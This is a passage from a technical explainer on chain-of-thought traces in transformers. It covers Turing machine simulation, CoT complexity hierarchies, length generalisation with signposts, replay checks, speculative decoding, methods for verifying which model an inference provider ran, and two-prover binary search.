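| 3 | 2 | 0 | return, 1, right | 1100 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | return, 0, right | 1100 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | return, 0, right | 1100 |
| 6 | 5 | blank | carry 2, blank, left | 1100 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | halt, 1, right | 1101 |

The trace contains only the tokens in the fourth column. With four states, three symbols and two directions, the alphabet has 24 tokens, however long the tape gets. But the transformer has to recompute the second and third columns at every step.

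Cell 4 shows why this is difficult. The input has a 1 in cell 4, but step 1 replaces it with a 0, and the head returns to that cell at steps 5 and 7. If the transformer took the symbol for step 7 from the input, it would read a 1 and carry again, and the counter would end at 1110 (fourteen).

(Merrill and Sabharwal's machines have a read-only tape for the input and separate tapes for work and output, so each of their tokens records a move for every tape. All their heads start at cell 0. The single tape and the different starting cell only keep the example short.)

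### How the transformer finds the symbol under the head

The head's position is its starting cell plus the sum of its moves, with −1 for left and +1 for right. Before step 7, the moves are −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 and −1. They add up to 0, so the head is back on cell 4.

Attention computes averages, so the transformer gets the sum divided by the number of tokens, and this number changes from step to step. The layer-norm hash, which the automaton construction used to compare fractions, also solves this problem. If the head is 2 cells from its start after 6 steps, the network has the numbers 2/6 and 1/6. If it is 2 cells away after 60 steps, the network has 2/60 and 1/60. Both pairs point in the same direction as (2, 1), and normalisation keeps only the direction. As a result, every token gets a vector that depends on the head's cell and not on the time:

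φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1)

where h is the position and i is the number of tokens in the average. As before, the product of two such vectors is 1 only if they match.

Next, the transformer has to find the last symbol written in that cell. Every earlier visit to the cell has a perfect score of 1, so the scores alone do not pick out the latest. Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty that shrinks along the text, which makes the latest visit win. The penalty must never outweigh the difference between the right cell and its neighbour, which is at least 1/(2i⁴) for cells numbered up to i. They build a small enough penalty from the quantity 1/i by repeated subtraction. The difference between 1/(i − 1) and 1/i is 1/(i(i − 1)), and two more rounds give

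6 / (i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3))

From the fifth token on, a hundredth of this number is below the limit. Near the thousandth token, however, the scores of two visits a few steps apart differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵, close to the smallest difference that 64-bit arithmetic can represent near 1. Logarithmic precision is again enough in theory.

This search works only if a token cannot attend to itself, since it would otherwise always be the best match for its own cell. Standard decoders let a token attend to itself, so the theorem assumes a slightly unusual mask.

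Attention returns a value even when the machine's head has never visited the current cell. The attention head therefore fetches the vector of the cell it found along with the symbol. If this vector differs from the current cell's vector, the current cell is new, and the network uses its original symbol, which it gets from the input or takes to be a blank. An average over several wrong cells cannot equal the current cell's vector, because the machine's head moves one cell at a time, so a new cell lies to the left or right of all visited cells, and the vector's first entry increases from left to right.

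Finally, a feed-forward network looks up the rule for the state and symbol and produces the next token. Like the automaton construction, this one does not need positional encodings. The earlier proof by Pérez and colleagues needed positional encodings containing i, 1/i and 1/i² for each position i, but a network with layer normalisation cannot represent an unbounded number such as i.

### The same run as a table of configurations

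A configuration of a Turing machine consists of its state, head position and tape contents at a given step. Another way to record a run is to write out every configuration in full, one below the other. The proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, uses such a table and expresses its rules as a logical formula. In the table below, the state appears next to the symbol under the head.

| Row | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
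|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (carry 1) | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (carry 1) | 0 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (carry 1) | 0 | 0 | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 (return) | 0 | blank |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (return) | blank |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | blank (return) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (carry 2) | blank |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank (halt) |

Each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours. For example, cell 3 in row 3 contains "0 (return)". In row 2, the head is on cell 2, in state "carry 1", and reads a 0. The rule moves the head right and changes its state to "return", so cell 3 keeps its 0 and receives the head. Cell 1 is also next to the head in row 2, but the head moves away from it, so its entry stays 1. If the head is not on any of the three entries above, the symbol carries over unchanged.

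Each step check of the table therefore reads four entries at positions known in advance. As with the running products of permutations, an AC0 circuit can make all 35 checks at once. It also has to compare the first row with the input.

The record of changes is shorter but harder to check. To check token 7, a verifier needs the state from token 6, the moves from tokens 1 to 6, and the symbol from token 5, and it has to search the trace to find which token holds that symbol. Finding the head requires counting left and right moves. AC0 circuits cannot decide whether a long list has as many left moves as right moves, so a verifier that recomputes the head's position this way needs the MAJORITY gates of TC0.

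In the example, the record of changes has 7 tokens and the table has 40 entries. For a run of t steps, the record of changes has t tokens, and the table has about t rows, each as wide as the part of the tape in use. The head can travel at most t cells, so the table has up to about t² entries if t is at least n. A run of a million steps on a thousand cells needs a million tokens as a record of changes and a billion entries as a table. Most of the table is repetition, since only two entries in each row differ from the row above. The table also takes more computation to generate. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the trace's length, to about t² for the record of changes and up to t⁴ for the table.

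The formats also differ in how a single error affects the checks on the rest of the record. If only one entry of the table is wrong, the only checks that can fail are those for that entry and the three entries that depend on it. In the record of changes, a wrong move shifts the head's apparent position for the rest of the run. If token 1 has "right" instead of "left" and the other six tokens stay the same, the checks for tokens 1, 2 and 5 fail. Token 5 is correct in the original run, but its check now fails because the head appears to be on cell 6, which is blank, and the rule for a blank is different.

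A compromise is to write the number of the head's cell into each token. A verifier can then check the position from the previous token alone. To check the symbol, it has to find an earlier token with the same cell number and make sure that no token in between has that number. An AC0 circuit can test all pairs of tokens at once, so it can check this record, which still has only t tokens. However, either the alphabet is no longer finite or each cell number takes up several tokens.

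### What a trace of a given length can do

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the power of traces in general. TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE(s) is the class it solves with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). CoT(t) is the class of problems that some transformer solves with about t(n) decoding steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove three relations between them:

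TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)

CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(n² + t²), up to logarithmic factors

The first is Theorem 2, and the other two come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. For the time bound, the machine stores the vectors that attention uses from every token. The input and the trace have n + t tokens, and each attends to at most n + t others, so the simulation takes about (n + t)² multiplications and additions of short numbers. For the space bound, the machine stores only the tokens written so far and recomputes the entire forward pass for each new token. This takes only logarithmic extra memory because a forward pass is in TC0 and TC0 lies within L.

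| Length of trace | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | No known problem that needs it | L, or TC0 by a sharper argument |
| Linear | All regular languages and everything else in TIME(n) | SPACE(n), and about n² time |
| Quadratic | Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a directed graph | SPACE(n²), and about n⁴ time |
| Polynomial | Everything in P | P |

The sharper limit for logarithmic traces, which Kolaitis and Sengupta include in their survey, comes from trying out all the possible traces in parallel.

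With linear traces, transformers can also simulate machines that count as they read. It is less clear whether they can recognise every context-free language, the kind that describes nested structures such as the syntax of most programming languages. That would require an ordinary algorithm that recognises each one in roughly quadratic time. The best known algorithms are slower, taking about as long on an input of length n as multiplying two n × n matrices.

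The quadratic figure for directed graphs comes from depth-first search, which takes linear time on a computer that can jump to any memory address but quadratic time on a tape. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that a shorter trace would suffice. The breadth-first trace of Amiri and colleagues is roughly linear in the size of the graph's description, though it assumes a different model of attention.

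Transformers with polynomial-length traces solve exactly the problems in P, because the upper and lower bounds match. If a Turing machine solves a problem in n^c steps, a transformer can solve it with a trace of about the same length. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer whose trace has length n^c in about n^(2c) steps, for c at least 1, which is still polynomial. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

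The lower bound relies on the mask described above, a generalised normalisation step, and attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches. The upper bounds hold with or without them.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Computing the output of a given circuit is P-complete, so it is in P and a transformer with a polynomial trace can solve it. If TC0 and P are different, which is unproved, a transformer without a trace cannot solve it for circuits of every size. The same is true of every other P-complete problem.

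By contrast, the claim that polynomial traces let transformers of this kind solve more problems than they could without a trace needs no unproved assumption. It follows from the bounds above and the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem states that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems if their time limit increases by somewhat more than a logarithmic factor. Let CoT(0) be the class of problems that a transformer solves without writing a trace. Up to logarithmic factors in the first step,

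CoT(0) ⊆ TIME(n²) ⊊ TIME(n³) ⊆ CoT(n³)

where ⊊ means that the first class lies inside the second and is smaller.

This can be proved even though it is unknown whether TC0 equals P, because a fixed-width transformer performs only about n² operations in one pass, while TC0 circuits may have n¹⁰⁰ gates. Some problems in P need more than n² operations, however the operations are arranged. The result therefore shows that a trace lets the network perform more operations, but it leaves open whether performing them in sequence is what matters. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a single pass at logarithmic precision captures all of TC0 if the width may grow polynomially with the input. If TC0 turned out to equal P, such wide networks could solve everything in P without a trace.

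The unconditional result also has little bearing on particular tasks, because the proof of the time hierarchy theorem constructs an artificial problem by having a machine simulate other machines and give the opposite answer. Most complexity theorists believe that circuit evaluation and other P-complete tasks also need a trace, but this remains a conjecture.

### Slightly longer traces solve more problems

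The same reasoning separates traces of different lengths. If t is at least n, the time bound puts CoT(t) inside TIME(t²) up to logarithmic factors. This class is strictly smaller than TIME(t^2.01), which lies inside CoT(t^2.01). The argument fails for smaller gaps, such as the one between linear and quadratic traces.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, close most of this gap. They prove that

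CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every function r with r(n) ≥ n that meets some mild conditions. The main ones are that r never decreases, has no enormous jumps, and is itself easy enough to compute. For example, transformers can solve more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n steps.

The usual proof of a hierarchy theorem needs a universal machine, which can read a description of any other machine and simulate it. Le and colleagues see no natural counterpart among transformers, because a transformer is a fixed set of layers and weights, not a list of rules that another transformer could read and follow. They instead use padding, which lengthens an input without making the problem harder.

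Suppose linear and quadratic traces were equally powerful, so that CoT(n) = CoT(n²). Take any problem that some transformer solves with m³ steps on inputs of length m.

1. Add about m^1.5 stars to the end of each input. The padded input has a length N of about m^1.5, so m³ is about N². A transformer that ignores the stars solves the padded problem with about N² steps.
2. By assumption, another transformer solves the padded problem with only about N steps, which is about m^1.5.
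3. A third transformer receives the original input without stars. It writes the stars itself, as the first part of its trace, and then continues like the transformer in step 2. In total, it needs a number of steps proportional to m^1.5, which is less than m².

Every problem in CoT(n³) would therefore be in CoT(n²), and so in CoT(n). Repeating the argument extends the equality to n⁵ and then to n⁹. But the time bounds show that CoT(n) and CoT(n⁹) are different, so the original assumption must be false. The argument takes three rounds starting from n² and ten starting from n^1.01.

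Most of the paper shows that transformers can carry out these steps. In step 1, the new transformer must avoid attending to the stars, copy the result for the last real symbol past them, and check that there are the right number of them. For this, Le and colleagues use positional encodings that contain the input length and the number of stars, information that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does not need. The time bounds still apply because both numbers are easy to compute from the input length.

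The theorem implies that some problems with quadratic traces have no trace of length n^1.99, so no general method can shorten every quadratic trace to that length. As before, the proof gives no natural example of such a problem. Le and colleagues leave open what happens below linear length, where padding does not work, and whether an extra logarithmic factor would add power. A tighter result might follow if a Turing machine could simulate a transformer in close to linear time, but each new token attends to all the earlier ones, and nobody knows how to avoid the resulting quadratic time.

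### What a model can learn and apply to longer inputs

Training may never find the parameters that Theorem 2 describes, but no training method can get around the upper bounds, because they apply to every transformer, however it was trained.

Kraus and colleagues prove their limit on longer inputs for an idealised learner. It sees all correct traces up to a certain length and chooses the simplest finite-precision transformer that fits them. According to earlier work, this learner is sure to generalise if a program in a small language called C-RASP can produce the trace. Such a program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add and compare these counts, and look back a fixed number of tokens.

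Their Theorem 3.4 states that if a C-RASP program writes the traces for a yes-or-no problem, then the problem is in TC0, no matter how long the traces are. In the proof, Alice has the input, and Bob has to write the trace without seeing it. The program contains a fixed number of counts, so Alice can send Bob their values at the end of the input using O(log n) bits. Bob can then continue the program for as long as it runs. The final answer depends only on Alice's message, and there are polynomially many possible messages, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table of outcomes for each message.

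A long trace therefore does not let such a program solve problems outside TC0, because the program can retrieve only a few counts from the input. The transformer in Theorem 2 avoids this limit by looking up single symbols anywhere in the input, using attention scores whose differences shrink as the text gets longer. Kraus and colleagues prove failure on problems outside TC0 only for the idealised learner, so real training runs may still succeed.

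Each way of recording the counter's run depends on one of the two operations that Kraus and colleagues blame for failures on longer inputs. The record of changes depends on retrieval, because the model needs the latest of several writes to the same cell. The configuration table depends on copying, because each row is almost a copy of the row above. Even with a trace, no C-RASP program can copy long strings that contain repetitions. Kraus and colleagues mention one earlier trace format, the Turing Programs of Hou and colleagues (2025), which generalises to longer inputs but doesn't allow repeated sequences in the input or the trace. This restriction makes copying easier but rules out some computations.

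Their own solution puts the unique labels described earlier, called signposts, on the cells of the tape. The resulting format can represent the run of any Turing machine. Each machine step takes four tokens: the state, the signpost of the head's cell, a separator, and the change to the symbol in that cell. The counter's run looks like this, without the separators:

| Step | State | Signpost | Change |
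|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry 1 | c4 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | carry 1 | c3 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | carry 1 | c2 | 0 → 1 |
| 4 | return | c3 | none |
| 5 | return | c4 | none |
| 6 | return | c5 | none |
| 7 | carry 2 | c4 | 0 → 1 |

Because each entry records both the old and the new symbol, the model can find a cell's current symbol by counting, without identifying which change came last. For each symbol, it starts with 1 if the cell originally held that symbol and 0 otherwise. It then adds 1 each time the cell changed to that symbol and subtracts 1 each time it changed from it. For example, cell 4 originally held a 1 and changed once before step 7, from 1 to 0. The total for the symbol 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 and the total for the symbol 0 is 0 + 1 = 1, so the cell contains a 0.

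With this format, Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer runs. The trace is about four times as long as the run, plus the tokens for the output. The number of signposts has to grow with the input, so the result does not contradict Theorem 3.4. A real model has a limited context window, so a fixed number of signposts would be enough. That number is half the window's length in tokens, or 50,000 signposts for a window of 100,000 tokens.

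As with numbered cells, a verifier can check each move from two neighbouring entries, but to check the symbol it must still go through all earlier changes to the same cell.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 or 50 items and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. For parity, a trace that records a new value only when the input contains a 1 generalised well to twice the training length, while the usual trace, which records a value for every bit, did not. For a permutation problem in which each step swaps two of five objects, signposts extended the usable length to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining them with recording changes improved the results further.

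These figures are encouraging but probably too favourable. For each format, Kraus and colleagues report their three best training runs, chosen using a validation set that included longer inputs. They also started the numbering of positions and signposts at random points during training, so the training data already included the labels needed for longer inputs. The experiments show that ordinary training can find solutions that generalise this far, but not how often it does.

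The formats also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, signposts generally improved accuracy on Boolean formulas and permutations, and tended to help more on longer problems. In another test, the models had to state the final values of variables in a short program without writing any intermediate steps. They did much better when a comment after each assignment gave the variable's old and new value. This suggests that a record of changes is easier for a transformer to read even when the transformer did not write it. For everyday reasoning, the main difficulty is deciding what should count as a cell and what as a change, since most real problems are not stated in terms of a Turing machine.

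## Re-running a finished trace in one forward pass

A replay check tests whether a given model would have written exactly this trace, token by token. It works for any deterministic model whose weights the verifier has. The verifier doesn't need to know what the tokens mean, as it would to check a list of permutation products or a record of a Turing machine's moves.

### Why a single pass is enough

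Let T(s) be the token that the model writes after the string s, and let y1, y2, ..., yt be a finished trace on the input x. The model would have written this trace exactly when

T(x · y1 · ... · y(i−1)) = yi for every i from 1 to t

One direction is immediate, because a model that wrote the trace produced each yi by evaluating the left-hand side. For the other direction, suppose all t equations hold. The model's first token on x is T(x), which equals y1. If its first i − 1 tokens agree with the trace, it next evaluates T on the same string as in equation i, so its next token is yi. By induction, it writes the entire trace. (The verifier also has to confirm that the trace stops where the model would stop.)

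Writing the trace takes t sequential decoding steps, since the model cannot compute y5 before it has y4. Once the trace is finished, every left-hand side is T applied to a known string, so a verifier can evaluate them all in parallel.

A decoder-only transformer can re-run a finished trace in one forward pass. Because no position uses information from later ones (causal masking), the vectors at y4 are the same whether or not y5 and later tokens follow. If the verifier feeds in x and the whole trace at once, the network computes at y4 exactly what it computed when y4 was the latest token, including its prediction for y5. Generation uses only the prediction at the last position, but Li and colleagues' formal definition includes an output distribution at every position. A replay check compares each prediction with the token that follows.

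If the trace has polynomial length, the check is in TC0. The forward pass is itself in TC0, comparing its predictions with the trace adds a constant number of levels, and one large AND gate combines the results. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses this check to prove that transformers with traces of logarithmic length stay within TC0.

Transformers with polynomially long traces can solve every problem in P, so every problem in P has witnesses that the model that writes them can also check in constant depth. The verifier accepts if the replay check passes and the last token is "accept". Exactly one trace passes for each input, so a passing trace that ends in "reject" proves that the answer is no. This does not show that P is in TC0, because the circuit must be given the trace.

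The faulty list of permutation products has one wrong step, step 3. If the model multiplies correctly and writes one token per product, the replay check finds a mismatch only at that step, because the model's later predictions start from the wrong product and agree with the trace again. Only the tokens before the first mismatch are certain to belong to the model's own run.

### Less waiting, the same amount of work

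Suppose a model with 32 layers generates a trace of 10,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. During generation, the model normally caches the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, called keys and values. For each new token, it then has to compute only that token's vectors and compare them with the stored ones.

| | Writing the trace | Checking the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that must run one after another | 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 | 32 |
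| Attention scores per head and layer | about 50 million | about 50 million |
| Times a token passes through a layer | 320,000 | 320,000 |

The 50 million is the sum 1 + 2 + ... + 10,000, since token i attends to i positions. A replay check therefore reduces sequential depth but saves hardly any arithmetic. It would save much arithmetic only compared with a generator without a cache, which would recompute the whole prefix for each token and need about 3,300 times as many attention scores.

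Checking a trace is still much faster than generating it. To generate one token, a graphics processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculation itself. A check fetches them once for many tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model on computers that its organisers did not control, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster. The two figures probably differ in part because busy servers generate many answers at once, so each fetch already serves several tokens. Both are far below the 10,000-fold reduction in depth.

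A step check can take much less computation than a replay check. For one step of a permutation product, a step check is a single table lookup, whereas a replay check by a model with 8 billion parameters takes around 16 billion arithmetic operations.

### A shallow step can still be complicated

A token can record a large step even though it comes from a shallow computation, because constant depth limits only how many operations follow one another. A TC0 circuit can perform many operations in parallel.

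To sort n numbers, for example, a circuit compares every pair at once and counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, breaking ties by position. A number with exactly six smaller ones belongs in seventh place. The comparisons take constant depth, and so does the counting with threshold gates, so the circuit's total depth doesn't grow with the length of the list. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform TC0 circuits can also multiply together n numbers of n bits each.

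A sufficiently wide transformer can compute any TC0 function in one pass, so it could read 1,001 numbers and write their median, or the middle bit of their product, as its next token. A replay check treats this token like any other because it repeats the same computation. A person reading the trace would see only the result, with no derivation, and would have to sort or multiply the numbers to check it.

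The permutation and circuit traces were easy to check because researchers chose formats with one small operation per entry. The architecture doesn't require a trained model to write its traces this way.

### Which model, which rules, which answer

A verifier can run three separate checks on a trace. A replay check tests whether this model wrote the trace, a step check tests whether each step follows by valid rules, and an answer check tests whether the answer is right.

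Suppose a model trained to reduce fractions to lowest terms has learned the bad rule of crossing out any digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The model wrote the first two traces below, and a person wrote the other two.

| Fraction | Trace | Replay check | Step check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | Cross out the 6s: 1/4 | passes | fails | passes |
| 12/24 | Cross out the 2s: 1/4 | passes | fails | fails |
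| 12/24 | Divide both by 12: 1/2 | fails | passes | passes |
| 12/24 | Divide both by 2: 6/12 | fails | passes | fails |

The replay check passes both times because the model executes its rule correctly. But the rule is wrong, and gives the right answer only for 16/64, by coincidence. The same check rejects a flawless solution because someone else wrote it. In the last row, the single step is valid, but the person stopped too early. A step check would catch this if it also tested whether the numerator and denominator of the final fraction still have a common divisor.

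Passing the replay check implies that the answer is right only if there is separate evidence that the model is right. Merrill and Sabharwal have such evidence for the transformer in their Turing machine theorem, because they built it by hand and proved what it computes. Trained language models usually have no such proof.

Checking the steps of a trace requires rules from outside the model, whereas re-running the trace requires the model's weights. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a deduction as a path through a graph whose edges are the permitted inferences. A verifier looks up every edge of the path at once and combines the results, which takes only constant depth, as re-running does. Nobody has a list of permitted inferences for reasoning in ordinary language, so researchers train verifiers on examples instead.

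### Speculative decoding

The most common use of the one-pass check is to make generation faster. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, let a small draft model write a few tokens and then run the large target model once over all of them. If the target model always chooses its most likely token, it keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token with its own prediction. If every token matches, the same pass also supplies the next one. With K drafted tokens, each pass therefore yields between 1 and K + 1 tokens, and the text is the same as if the target model had written it alone.

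The algorithm discards everything after the first mismatch. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) applies the same rule to a model that revises its own solutions, using the old solution as the draft. The model checks the old text in blocks and switches to ordinary generation as soon as the revision departs from it. If the entire old text passes, the revision has changed nothing, and the system uses its remaining computation for a fresh attempt.

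When the target model samples its tokens at random, there is no single correct token to compare the draft with, so Leviathan and colleagues use a random acceptance rule. Let p and q be the probabilities that the target and draft models assign to a token. The algorithm accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens with p > q, with probability proportional to p − q. The example below uses an alphabet of three tokens.

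| Token | Target p | Draft q | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes B too often, so the target model rejects two-fifths of those proposals and replaces them with A. The resulting probabilities equal p exactly, as they would for any pair of draft and target distributions. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from p. Here the shortcut would produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.52, 0.36 and 0.12, which doesn't match the target model's distribution.

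If the target model accepts each token with probability α, independently of the others, one pass over K drafted tokens yields on average

(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. In the table, α is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. With five drafted tokens, this gives 3.69 tokens per pass. But the target model also does the arithmetic for six positions each time, so it performs 1.63 times as many operations as ordinary generation, even if the draft costs nothing. The extra work goes into tokens that it rejects. In practice, Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion parameters.

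Whether a model accepts a draft's tokens is a poor measure of the draft's quality. In *Judge Decoding* (2025), Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues had GPT-4o answer general questions, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, and checked the answers against the most likely tokens of Llama-3.1-405B. On average, the Llama model accepted only about two tokens before the first rejection. It also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in carefully edited Wikipedia summaries. When a small Llama model checked the large one's drafts, it accepted slightly fewer tokens than the large model accepted from the small one, although the large model's drafts were better.

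Bachmann and colleagues therefore replaced the comparison with a small classifier that judges whether a token is correct. They trained it on 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Generation became up to nine times faster than with the large model alone, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. However, the output is no longer guaranteed to match what the large model would have written.

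### Finding out which model produced a text

Many people use open models through companies that run them on their own hardware. Such a provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. It could also run the model incorrectly by mistake. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how the model called external tools.

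If a customer with a copy of the weights ran a replay check and demanded an exact match, the check would reject honest providers. The hardware, the software and even the other requests a server is handling affect the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. In the formal argument, T is a fixed function, but a real server computes a slightly different one each time. Karvonen and colleagues report an experiment in which a large Qwen model was run 1,000 times on the same prompt, with the most likely token selected at every step, and produced 80 different outputs.

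*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates this noise by comparing internal values instead of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones, and packs them into a 258-byte proof. The verifier runs one pass over the prompt and the answer, computes the same values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

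| Change between generation and check | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Different graphics processors | at most 20 |
| Different software for attention | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, and a validation took 81 milliseconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The perfect score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same measurements. They also report only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and Karvonen and colleagues judge that the fixed thresholds fail to detect such minor changes.

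A more basic weakness is that TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over it once, and submit the values from that run, which would match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability", since it shows only that the advertised model could process the text this way, and any text would pass.

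Token-DiFR also checks the tokens. It relies on random sampling being repeatable if the server and the verifier use the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can add the same random numbers to its own scores, and more than 98 per cent of its tokens then match the server's exactly.

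For the rest, the method measures how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's choice. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.30 for "cat", 5.29 for "dog" and 1.50 for "fish". If the provider wrote "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding can easily explain. If it wrote "fish", the gap is 3.80, which suggests a different model or a faulty sampler. A single token is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of trusted machines.

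Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and counted only detection rates at which at most 1 per cent of honest batches raise a false alarm. They detected a model quantised to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting a model that stored only its cached keys and values in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Slightly altered models are hard to detect because more than 95 per cent of their tokens are often the same as the original's.

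The results were weaker for the largest model when the trusted machines included different kinds of hardware, and the standard score failed to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A score that gives more weight to rare large gaps did better. For that model, Karvonen and colleagues left one software library out of the main comparison because its honest runs differed from the others about as much as runs with 8-bit storage did. The verifier therefore has to decide, in part, which differences to treat as rounding and which to treat as signs of a different model.

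Token-DiFR also requires providers to reveal their sampling procedure and let customers set the seed. A customer who can't set the seed can request answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, but a dishonest provider could run the full model only for those requests. The method has not been tested with speculative decoding, which uses random numbers differently and would need its own version of the check.

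Each of these checks takes about as much arithmetic as the original answer, so verifiers check random samples. The *INTELLECT-2* project, which used TOPLOC, rewarded contributors for valid batches and penalised them for invalid ones, without telling them which batches the verifier would inspect. If a provider falsifies 1 per cent of its answers and every check is reliable, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified answer. But the same 300 checks would almost certainly miss a single falsified answer among a million.

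Customers of closed models cannot run any of these checks, because they do not have the weights. Cryptographic proofs could give them a check that doesn't need the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to prepare a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to prove it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor while the weights stay secret. Such a proof would show that the provider has a trace that complies with the advertised model, regardless of which machine computed it.

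The paper argues that a provider gains nothing by computing such a trace afterwards, because this takes at least as much work as honest generation. That is plausible if work means arithmetic. But a provider that already has a text from a model that needs less compute can process it in parallel, three to five times as fast as generating it, by Karvonen and colleagues' figures. The time saved may still make cheating worthwhile unless the proof also covers how the provider chose each token.

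## Checking one disputed step instead of all of them

A step check and a replay check both cover the whole trace, even if a parallel machine checks all the steps at once. A verifier with little time might instead check a few steps at random. If exactly one of T steps is wrong and the verifier checks k different steps, it finds the error with probability k/T. With 100 checks on a million steps, that probability is 1 in 10,000, and a 95 per cent chance would take 950,000 checks. A single error still matters, because one wrong product in a sequence of a million permutations is enough to make the final result wrong.

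As with the random checks on dishonest providers, sampling works well only when errors are common. To check a trace by reading only a small part of it, a verifier therefore needs either someone to tell it where to look or a trace in which one error forces many others.

### Two provers and a binary search

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client who hires several servers to run a program it cannot run alone. The client learns the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

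If all the servers give the same answer, the client accepts it. If two disagree, their runs started from the same state and ended in different ones, so they diverged at some step. The client asks both for the state halfway through. If the two states match, the client searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each round halves the interval, until the servers agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it. The client carries out that step and sees which server is wrong. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough for a million steps.

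The table applies this search to the six permutation products from earlier. One prover has the correct list, and the other has the list with the error in step 3.

| Round | Product requested | Honest prover | Faulty prover | Remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd | 14325 | 14352 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1st | 21345 | 21345 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2nd | 13452 | 13452 | 3 |

The client now applies the third shuffle, 13254, to 13452 and gets 14325, so the second prover loses. If a faulty prover returns to the correct states and then leaves them again, the search may end at a later divergence instead of the first. The verdict is still right, because the honest prover's states are correct before and after the disputed step.

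A running product is a complete state and takes only five digits, but a Turing machine's configuration may fill millions of cells. The servers therefore send a short hash of each state, called a fingerprint. If the hash function is collision-resistant, nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint, so equal fingerprints mean equal states, and a server cannot swap a state after committing to it. The servers can compute the fingerprint as a tree in which each node hashes the two nodes below it. To reveal one cell out of a million, a server sends that cell and about 20 hashes, so the final check takes little computation.

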